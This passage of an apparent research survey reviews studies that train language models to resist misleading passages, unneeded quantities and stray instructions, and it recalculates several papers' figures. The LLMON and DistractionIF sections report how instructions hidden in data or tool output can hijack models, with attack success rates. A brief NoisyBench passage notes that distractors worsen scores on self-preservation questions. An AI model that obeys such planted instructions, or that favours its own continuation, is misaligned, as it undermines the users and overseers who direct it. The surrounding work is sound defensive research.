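The best evidence that the models learned to resist distractors is the column for hard passages with the answer present, where the model had to find one right passage among four misleading ones. Scores there rose by six or seven points at 3B and by two or three at 8B. But those test passages came from the same search methods and the same families of written distractors as the training passages, so the improvement could come from a general ability to compare a passage with the question, or from familiarity with the four kinds of misleading paragraph Claude wrote.

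Ordinary search results are a better test of generality, and when they contained the answer, training on the hard mixture gave worse results in five of the six rows. On WebQuestions the 8B model also lost 2.5 points, while the 3B model gained 2.6. Search results contain natural distractors, so a general rule for rejecting distractors should have helped. The losses may have occurred because the training made the models rely more on memory, even when the passages were sound. The models may also have learned to distrust claims on which several passages agree, because the hard mixture is designed to include at most one passage with the answer, while ordinary results often include several.

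The overall averages favour the hard mixture because they weight hard passages more heavily. Amiraz and colleagues describe each test set as balanced between the three sources, but their averages fit a test in which hard passages make up half the items. If each source made up a third of the items, the hard mixture's lead over the retrieved set on Natural Questions would shrink from 2.1 points to 0.2 for the 3B model and from 2.5 to 0.6 for the 8B model.

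The experiment also can't isolate the effect of variety. Amiraz and colleagues chose the most distracting passages from every source at once, so the hard mixture was both more varied and more difficult than the retrieved set. They didn't train on one family at a time or hold a family out. Training on equally distracting passages from a single source would separate the two effects.

### Altered names, places and dates

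In *PRISMRAG*, Kachuee, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025) at Meta used a single method of making distractors but tested it on passages from other sources. A language model took a passage that answers a question and changed the names, places or dates in it. For example, given a question about when builders finished the Harrow Lighthouse, the model first makes the question vaguer ("When did builders finish the lighthouse?") and then writes a copy of the passage in which builders finish the Marlow Lighthouse in 1869. Both passages answer the vague question, but only the original answers the question about Harrow. The copy is therefore correctly labelled a distractor only if the training example keeps the specific question.

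A language model then grades each copy from 1 to 5 for relevance, how distracting it is, and format. The process repeats until the copy scores at least 4, for up to five attempts. The format grade penalises a copy that differs in length from the original or loses its line breaks and tables, because a reader could use those differences to tell which passage was fake. This check removes some of the attack-specific cues a model might otherwise learn. At least one cue remains, because each training example contains exactly one original web page and exactly one copy rewritten by a language model.

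These distractors made up 2,589 of the 10,342 training examples. The rest taught the model to write a plan for answering the question before reasoning through it. Kachuee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B on the combined data and tested it on twelve benchmarks. Their factuality score is the percentage of accurate answers minus the percentage of hallucinated ones, so a refusal scores higher than a false answer. The average score rose from 78.4 to 83.8.

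More than a third of that rise came from TechQA, a benchmark of technical support questions, where the score went from 58 to 82. The model's refusal rate there fell from 21% to 7%, while its hallucination rate rose from 3% to 4%. The model got better at giving complete answers, but the TechQA results provide no evidence that it became harder to mislead.

The evidence about distractors comes from Kachuee and colleagues, who removed each component in turn and measured the results on CRAG, a benchmark of 643 questions with retrieved web pages. The last column gives factuality recalculated from their other figures.

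| Version | Accurate | Hallucinated | Missing | Factuality as reported | Accurate minus hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, no fine-tuning | 59.1 | 24.9 | 16.0 | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| Full PrismRAG training | 62.1 | 22.9 | 15.1 | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| Without distractors | 59.3 | 23.2 | 17.6 | 37.0 | 36.1 |
| Without planning | 62.4 | 23.2 | 12.3 | 36.1 | 39.2 |

In the reported factuality scores, the distractors contributed 2.2 points and the planning 3.1. By the paper's own definition of factuality, the distractors contributed 3.1 points and the planning nothing. The shares in the last row add up to only 97.9%, so at least one of them is wrong. Either way, the model did better with the distractors than without them, although a difference of two or three points on 643 questions could easily be chance. Adding the distractors to the planning data raised accuracy by 2.8 points, mostly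 by turning missing answers into correct ones. It lowered hallucinations by only 0.3 points, although Kachuee and colleagues credit the distractors with reducing hallucinations in particular.

The gain on CRAG is small, but unlike the larger gains in *The Distracting Effect*, it can't have come from the model recognising altered copies, because CRAG's passages are ordinary web pages.

PrismRAG had the opposite effect on memory from the hard mixture. Without passages, accuracy fell on all four datasets. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it fell from 20% to 14%, while unanswered questions rose from 44.1% to 64.0% and hallucinations fell from 35.9% to 22.0%. PrismRAG's distractor examples always include the right passage, so the model gets no practice answering without it. The planning examples may also have made the model more likely to leave questions unanswered, but Kachuee and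 colleagues didn't test the two components separately in these tests.

The clearest loss was on FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial reports. Factuality there fell from 83 to 71. Kachuee and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on the same source material with four other methods, and three of them lowered the score too. Training directly on the answers gave 68, and two methods that train on written reasoning gave 72 and 75. The fourth, which teaches the model to quote the relevant text first, kept the score at 83. These results suggest that the altered passages weren't the main cause, since fine-tuning without them did similar harm. But the component tests covered only CRAG, so nobody has traced the loss to either part of the training, and each score is based on 100 questions.

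A newer study, *RAGShaper* (2026), reports a much larger effect for an agent trained to search for its own evidence. Average EM fell from 48.8 to 33.8 when the training omitted both distractors and a step that injects noise into the demonstrations the agent learns from, so the 15-point drop can't be attributed to distractors alone.

### Hedges and hypotheticals

Older experiments help explain why hedged passages are so distracting. In *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024) gave models single sentences about invented people and things, so that memory could neither help nor interfere. They altered "The Zogloxians fought for women's rights" in several ways so that it no longer answered the question "What did the Zogloxians fight for?" One version denied the statement, one called it unlikely, one said that the Zogloxians "might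 have" fought for women's rights, and two made it conditional. Each version had 50 examples, and the correct response was always to abstain.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 recognised simple negation fairly well, but Mixtral had more trouble with it. Most of the models did worse when the sentence called the claim unlikely, and all of them did much worse with conditionals and especially modal verbs. In 94.64% of the cases where GPT-3.5 failed to abstain, it treated the qualified sentence as a plain assertion. These models are several generations old, so their error rates are out of date, but the order of difficulty matches the later finding that modal passages distract more than negated ones.

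Basmov and colleagues also tested models on real facts, and most abstained more often when the hedged claim contradicted what they had learned in training. A false hedged claim about a famous building may therefore distract models less than the same claim about an obscure one.

The researchers left worked examples out of their prompts because their sentences have a simple, consistent structure, and they expected a model shown examples to copy the surface pattern without understanding the meaning.

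### Negations of the wrong answer and of the right one

Experiments on negation have found different levels of harm, largely because they negate different things. Amiraz and colleagues use passages that negate only a wrong answer. Other experiments negate the right answer, as in "builders did not finish the Harrow Lighthouse in 1874", which contradicts any passage that gives 1874 as the year.

In *Sieve and Sage*, Won, An and Lee (2026) used the second kind. They took sets of retrieved passages that answered a question and changed one document in each set. A conflicting document has a wrong answer in place of the right one. A negated document keeps the right answer but denies the statement about it. An "adversarial" document moves the claim to another subject, much like an entity swap. The table shows the accuracy of a language model without fine-tuning.

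| Dataset | Questions | Original passages | Conflicting | Other subject | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, Google results | 30 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 43.3 |
| Natural Questions, Wikipedia | 327 | 32.4 | 24.5 | 30.0 | 54.7 |
| WebQuestions | 264 | 24.2 | 20.5 | 22.4 | 46.2 |
| RealtimeQA | 25 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 48.0 |
| MedQA | 57 | 35.1 | 22.8 | 24.6 | 49.1 |

The negated documents raised accuracy by 14 to 24 points. Won and colleagues attribute this to the words the documents share with the right answer. A model that reads "the Burj Khalifa is not the tallest building" and replies "Burj Khalifa" has ignored the negation, but the scoring program finds the expected name and marks the reply correct. The rise is therefore a sign that the model matched words, and it does not show that negated passages are harmless. The label is also doubtful, because one passage now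 supports the answer and another contradicts it.

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) compared negation with swapped entities and swapped numbers by editing up to three retrieved passages before Llama 3.1 8B read them. The model repeated a false value in 15.2% of runs with swapped entities, 15.2% with swapped numbers and 1.1% with negation. Part of this difference arises because a swap puts a rival answer such as "Madrid" into the passage, while a negation adds only a word like "never", which gives the model no rival answer to repeat.

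An earlier version of Fasolino's study ranked entity swaps as the most damaging edit and negation as the least. Fasolino withdrew the ranking after finding that the programs often failed to make the edits. When asked to alter all three passages, the number program did so in only 6% of cases, because many passages contain no number to change, and the negation program did so in 37%. Any comparison of edit families that counts the distractors requested rather than those produced has the same problem. The study also had only 37 distinct questions, and the differences between families in how often they turned a right answer into a wrong one could have been due to chance.

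### A detector tested on unseen families

Won and colleagues also ran one of the few held-out tests in this literature. They trained a separate, much smaller model to detect distractors instead of training a language model to answer despite them. If the detector finds a distractor in a set of passages, the system declines to answer or removes passages one at a time to find a clean set. On 113 flagged sets from Natural Questions, removing passages raised accuracy from 24.7% to 86.7%.

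The detector's training sets contained either conflicting documents or no distractors, and none contained negated documents or documents about another subject. After training on about 800 sets from Natural Questions, it was tested on MedQA, a medical dataset, and scored 50.0 on conflicting documents, 63.2 on negated documents and 62.7 on documents about another subject. Adding fewer than 200 astronomy examples to its training raised these scores to 80.0, 100 and 100. Won and colleagues conclude that the detector learned to find inconsistencies between documents rather than memorising particular kinds of noise.

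The perfect score on documents about another subject is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Won and colleagues checked that those documents did not contradict the right answer, so a detector of inconsistencies should have found few in them. In all three families, however, a language model expanded each altered sentence into a full passage, while the documents in the clean training sets came from a search system. The detector could have learned to recognise machine-written text, much as the models in AdvRACE could have recognised machine-written options, and this cue would carry over perfectly to any family from the same generator.

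Machine style can't be the whole explanation. The full system's F1 for recognising sets that contain distractors was 0.96 on MedQA and 0.73 on WebQuestions, but only 0.34 on RAG-Bench, a dataset from Fang and colleagues' work on RAAT. Two of the three distractor families in the RAG-Bench test came from Won and colleagues' own generator, so the detector should have caught most of them whether it had learned to spot contradictions or machine-written prose. A more direct check would be to have the same language model write passages that state the right answer and see whether the detector flags them, as it would if it had learned machine style rather than contradictions.

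## Distractors in reasoning and instruction-following models

Most of the distractors discussed so far offer a wrong answer. Reasoning models and assistants also encounter distractors that offer no answer, such as an old conversation, a quantity that the calculation doesn't need, or a stray instruction in a document. Researchers have trained models on all of these since 2025. The training usually helped against the kinds of distractor it included, but few of the tests covered other kinds. In the one experiment that compared training on a mixture with training on only the hardest distractors, using only the hardest worked better.

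### NoisyBench

*Lost in the Noise* adds distractors to 11 existing test sets, which cover retrieval, reasoning, alignment and tool use. The resulting benchmark, NoisyBench, has 2,766 questions, each in four versions. One version is clean. In the others, the question follows a long stretch of random documents, random chats, or a hard negative, which resembles the question's topic but doesn't help to answer it. The retrieval test sets came with their own hard negatives, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rest. A language model then checked that each one neither changed the answer nor gave it away.

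| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

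Hard negatives lowered every model's scores the most. The paper's headline loss of up to 80% comes from the last row and depends heavily on the use of the harmonic mean, 11 / Σ(1/xᵢ), in which one very low score outweighs several good ones. The Llama model's score on a retail customer-service test fell from 10.2 to 0.8, which sharply lowered its harmonic mean. Its arithmetic mean fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45%.

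The paper also argues that random text is enough to make a model misaligned. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 84.4 to 53.7 on questions about self-preservation after a random chat is better evidence for this than the scores the paper cites from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. The cited BBQ drops, from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek-R1, occurred with hard negatives. With random documents, the two models still scored 90.0 and 87.0.

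Adding hard negatives may have made some of the BBQ labels incorrect. One question introduces two parents, Noor and Miguel, who refuse to sign a school form, and asks who strictly obeys their husband. The official answer is that there isn't enough information. With the distractor in place, a model chose Noor, and its reasoning refers to a story in which she accepts the view of her husband, Omar. That story is weak evidence, but it bears directly on the question.

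Real inputs often contain several kinds of distractor at once. In one study, combining kinds while keeping the total length constant reduced accuracy more than any single kind did. This is a reason to train on mixtures, although it doesn't show that such training works.

### Four remedies

The training set, NoisyInstruct, uses the same three kinds of distractor. Its questions come from an Nvidia collection of mathematics, code, science and conversation. Each example has a question and an answer, and may also have a distractor, a hint, or both. A hint is background text that helps without stating the answer. For example, for a question about two tangents to a parabola, the hint is that a tangent meets the curve at exactly one point, so the discriminant of the resulting equation must be zero.

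The researchers compared four remedies. Prompting used a format designed for finding relevant text in a long input. Context engineering had a language model revise the prompt or keep notes for later questions. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to reproduce a reference answer and the helpful information. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers and a judge model rewarded the correct ones. A second version added a "rationale-aware reward" (RARE) whenever the model copied or paraphrased the helpful information in a marked part of its reasoning.

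| Model and distractor | No remedy | Prompting | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | With RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, documents | 35.7 | 34.8 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, chat | 34.8 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, hard negative | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| Llama-8B, documents | 11.6 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-8B, chat | 23.0 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
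| Llama-8B, hard negative | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, documents | 45.5 | 45.6 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, chat | 49.4 | 48.6 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, hard negative | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The first figure in the last column is a correction. The paper reports 55.5, a 55% gain, but the harmonic mean of its eleven scores for that row is 44.7, a 25% gain. The starting scores of both Qwen models also differ from those in the benchmark table, and the paper doesn't explain why.

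Reinforcement learning with RARE gave the best result in all nine rows, though the largest model gained only one to three points. Prompting made little difference except to Llama-8B. In the paper's chart, the three context engineering methods brought little or no improvement. They sometimes discarded text that the task needed, and the language model doing the cleaning was exposed to the same distractors.

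The training data included every kind of distractor in the benchmark. The random documents and chats came from different collections than the benchmark's, and the training distractors were not very similar to the test distractors, so the models can't have memorised the test distractors. They could still have learned a separate habit for each kind. The best evidence that the gains don't come merely from familiarity with Gemini's style is from the three retrieval tests, whose hard negatives were part of the original datasets. With RARE, all three models improved on all three tests, by 1.7 to 22.2 points.

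### Why reinforcement learning did better

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every word in a response that the model did not write. It therefore trains a reasoning model to imitate unfamiliar text even where the model's own solution was sound. *Lost in the Noise* attributes the performance losses to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier abilities.

Reinforcement learning starts from what the model already does. The algorithm here, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards. The standard form gives answer *i* the advantage

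Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where r holds the rewards of the group. The researchers sampled three answers per question. If one is correct, the rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are about 1.4, −0.7 and −0.7, so training makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. If all three succeed or all three fail, every advantage is zero and the question teaches nothing. Most of the change therefore happens on questions that the model can sometimes solve, and a separate penalty keeps it close to the original.

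A model can earn a reward for the final answer by ignoring the distractor, but also by guessing or remembering the answer. RARE rewards the model for finding the useful text. Since both versions of reinforcement learning used the same distractors, the 0.2 to 6.6 points that RARE added can't come from variety in the data.

The case against supervised fine-tuning is weaker than it appears in the table. For Llama-8B with random documents, the harmonic mean fell from 11.6 to 8.9 because one score dropped from 1.7 to 1.1, while the ordinary average rose from 36.2 to 41.3. The Qwen scores did fall, but the researchers didn't fine-tune a model on the same questions without distractors, so the distractors may not be the cause. They also used a learning rate ten times higher than for reinforcement learning and cut examples off at 8,192 tokens. NoisyBench's distractors average over 12,000 tokens on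 most tasks, so if the training distractors were as long, many examples were truncated. In earlier work by Amiraz and colleagues, fine-tuning on hard passages raised average scores, though their models gave short answers without long reasoning.

### Unneeded quantities in arithmetic

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, studied a form of misleading number for which label validity is guaranteed. Their benchmark, GSM-DC, represents each problem as a graph. Every node is a quantity, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. A program picks a path that leads to the answer, then adds quantities that may depend on the path but never feed into it. The correct answer therefore can't change. One problem, slightly reworded, goes as follows:

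> Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets. Engineering Campus has 4 T&T Supermarkets. Science Park has one more Zion Market than Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets. The number of Seafood Supermarkets on Arts Campus is the sum of its T&T Supermarkets, its Meat Markets and Science Park's Zion Markets. Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as Science Park has Zion Markets. How many Meat Markets does Arts Campus have?

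Science Park has 3 + 1 = 4 Zion Markets, so Arts Campus has 4 × 4 = 16 Meat Markets. GSM-DC keeps only the remainder after division by 5, to avoid errors with large numbers, so the answer is 1. The sentences about Engineering Campus and the Seafood Supermarkets are distractors. The one about the Seafood Supermarkets is more tempting because it mentions every quantity in the solution.

Models that had not trained on these problems did worse as the number of distractors grew. On five-step problems, Grok-3 Beta's share of fully correct solutions fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as roughly proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors, and give δ as 0.49 for Grok at five steps. But Grok's error rate rose only from 57% to 81%, which implies a δ of about 0.13, whereas a δ of 0.49 would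 have pushed the error rate above 100%.

The training experiment used Llama 3.2 1B and 30,000 problems of 2 to 15 steps. It compared training on clean problems, on three levels of distraction and on a mixture of the levels, then tested the models on problems of up to 22 steps. The table gives the percentage of solutions in which every step was correct.

| Training problems | 2–15 steps, distractors | 2–15 steps, clean | 16–22 steps, distractors | 16–22 steps, clean |
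|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 35.9 | 82.0 | 13.2 | 17.1 |
| Light | 64.8 | 67.3 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Medium | 65.8 | 69.4 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Hard | 78.0 | 82.3 | 18.6 | 19.9 |
| Mixed | 73.2 | 78.1 | 15.3 | 15.6 |

Within the training range, training on hard distractors more than doubled accuracy on problems with distractors without reducing it on clean ones. Outside that range, every model did badly, mainly because the problems were too long. Distractors lowered the hard-trained model's accuracy by only 1.3 points on these problems, compared with 3.9 for the clean-trained model. This suggests that some resistance carried over to longer problems, although they also contained fewer distractors. Adding a second model to score each step and guide the search raised the hard-trained model's accuracy from 18.6% to 24.2%.

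Training with light or medium distractors appears to have made the model worse outside the range than clean training did, but this result is suspicious. The level depends on the number of added quantities, and "light" adds none to problems of 11 to 15 steps and at most one or two to shorter problems. Such a small change is unlikely to lower scores on clean problems within the range by nearly 15 points. The drop may instead come from variation between runs or from some other difference between the training sets, and either would also cast doubt on the five-point gap between hard and mixed training.

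Yang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of distractors matters more than their variety. However, their mixture varied only the number of distractors, all from the same templates, so the experiment doesn't compare one family of distractors with several. The design does keep wording from becoming a shortcut, because needed and unneeded sentences look alike. The Seafood sentence, for example, would become essential if the question asked about Seafood Supermarkets. Switching the question from the Harrow to the Marlow Lighthouse would prevent the same shortcut.

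### Instructions inside the reference text

A distractor can also be a stray instruction that competes with the user's task. For example, a user might ask for a translation of meeting notes that contain a leftover "Output as JSON". The model should translate the notes without converting them to JSON. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Helpfulness*, built a benchmark of such cases, DistractionIF. Each item has one real instruction and a reference text containing three stray ones. A program draws the stray instructions from a pool of more than 40, and Gemini 3 Pro works them into the text as side remarks or to-do notes. A response passes only if it completes the task, follows none of the stray instructions and keeps the required format.

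Larger models often did worse. In the Qwen3 family, without written reasoning, the average pass rate fell from 66.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% at 235 billion. Reasoning lowered the scores of Qwen3's dense models (up to 32 billion parameters), which use all their parameters for every word, but raised the scores of the three models that activate only part of their network at a time. *Lost in the Noise* also found that long reasoning went with lower accuracy when hard negatives were present, as the longer of five answers to the same question tended to be less accurate.

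To explain the effect of size, Su and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text likely:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)).

The ratio of a distracted response's perplexity to a correct one's fell from 2.24 for the smallest model to 1.30 for the 32-billion-parameter model, so the two perplexities were closer for the larger model. But the distracted responses all came from the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, and a large Qwen model may assign them low perplexity simply because its own writing is similar.

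They then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,000 new items, rewarding it for the share of the five criteria it met. All the training items put the instruction and the text in a single message.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and text in one message | 54.0 | 66.0 |
| Text first, instruction in a later message | 63.4 | 66.3 |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 60.0 | 75.5 |
| IFEval, ordinary instructions | 82.1 | 83.0 |

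The largest gain, 15.5 percentage points, came in a layout not used in training, so the model had not just learned where to expect the stray instructions. The IFEval score suggests that it had not become reluctant to follow instructions in general. However, the training items came from the same generator as the test, and Su and colleagues don't report holding out any of the 40 or so stray instructions. The perplexity ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51. The trained model averaged 69.3% over the three layouts, while the smallest model averaged 66.0% with a much higher ratio, so the ratio is at best a partial explanation.

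### Does a larger model solve the problem?

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh attributed the small ELECTRA's losses to a lack of capacity. DistractionIF shows that size alone does not protect a model against stray instructions. A small model may pass partly because it does not identify a casual remark as a request, and a larger one that does has more opportunity to follow it.

The kind of distractor seems to matter. *Lost in the Noise* tested the same Qwen3 family and found that larger models were somewhat more robust, though most of the improvement came between 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the 14 and 32 billion models were nearly identical. Greater ability helps a model notice that a document is irrelevant to the question, but it doesn't help the model determine whose instructions to follow.

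Neither result directly refutes the ELECTRA claim, which was about learning from distractors during training. A proper test would train models of several sizes on the same stray instructions, but Su and colleagues trained only one size.

### Marking the real task

In *LLMON*, Hind, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) proposed a markup language that explicitly marks which instruction the model should follow. Each instruction and each piece of data goes in its own named block, and a separate execution block names the instruction to carry out and the data to use. For example, a prompt might contain two texts and requests to summarise, count words and translate. If the execution block names the word count and the first text, the model should count the words in that text and ignore everything else.

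Shbita, Hind and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON*, added distractors to training data in this format. They made 133,000 variants of 67,000 ordinary examples, adding one to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data to each. The execution block and the correct output stayed the same. The competing instructions came from the same pool as the real ones, so a request to translate is the task in one example and a distractor in another, and the model can't use its wording to determine whether to follow it.

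Without a marker, a model has to infer which instruction has authority from its position, its tone and the surrounding text, all of which can mislead. A marker lets the model read a name and find the matching block instead. In a sense it is a shortcut that the designers supply on purpose, and it is safe as long as the software around the model labels the blocks correctly, because the delimiters are reserved symbols that ordinary text can't produce.

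The trained models resisted most attacks that hide instructions in data. On a benchmark of attacks in text, the success rate fell from 100% to 0.1% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 96.3% to 0.02% for an 8-billion-parameter model. For attacks in tool output, it fell from 99.2% to 5.6% and from 52.8% to 3.1%, respectively. The models did less well in a broader search for weaknesses, resisting 90.3% and 83.6% of hidden instructions in the familiar part of the test and 79.0% and 75.9% in the part meant to differ from it. They resisted only about a third of direct attacks, in which the harmful instruction is the user's own and the marker points to it. The larger model also lost 4.5 points in mathematics.

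Shbita and colleagues didn't train a version of the model without the distractor variants, which made up only about 1% of the 4.6 billion training tokens. Another 130,000 examples contained hidden attacks for the model to ignore, and a final stage trained it on about 1,000 pairs of better and worse responses to such attacks. Any of these could have produced much of the model's resistance.

The earlier study comes closest to an ablation. Hind and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on the same underlying data, once in ordinary chat format and once with the markup and added distractors. On 100 prompts with competing instructions, the chat-trained models scored 0.0% and 0.4%, and the others scored 84.0% and 83.4%. The comparison changes the format and the distractors together. It also favors the models trained with markup, because the test uses execution blocks, which the chat-trained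 models had never learned to read. Both the test and the training data draw on the Alpaca instruction set, and the paper doesn't report checking for overlap.

Another of their experiments, which needed no training, used the markers to block the model's access to the unselected instructions while it generated a response. Three standard instruction-following models improved from 41–43% to 69–72%. The remaining failures probably had causes other than the competing instructions, such as unfamiliarity with the markup.

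This kind of marker doesn't solve the original question-answering problem. In the lighthouse passage, the sentences about Harrow and Marlow would be in the same data block, and the execution block would name the question and the passage. The model would still have to work out which sentence answers the question.
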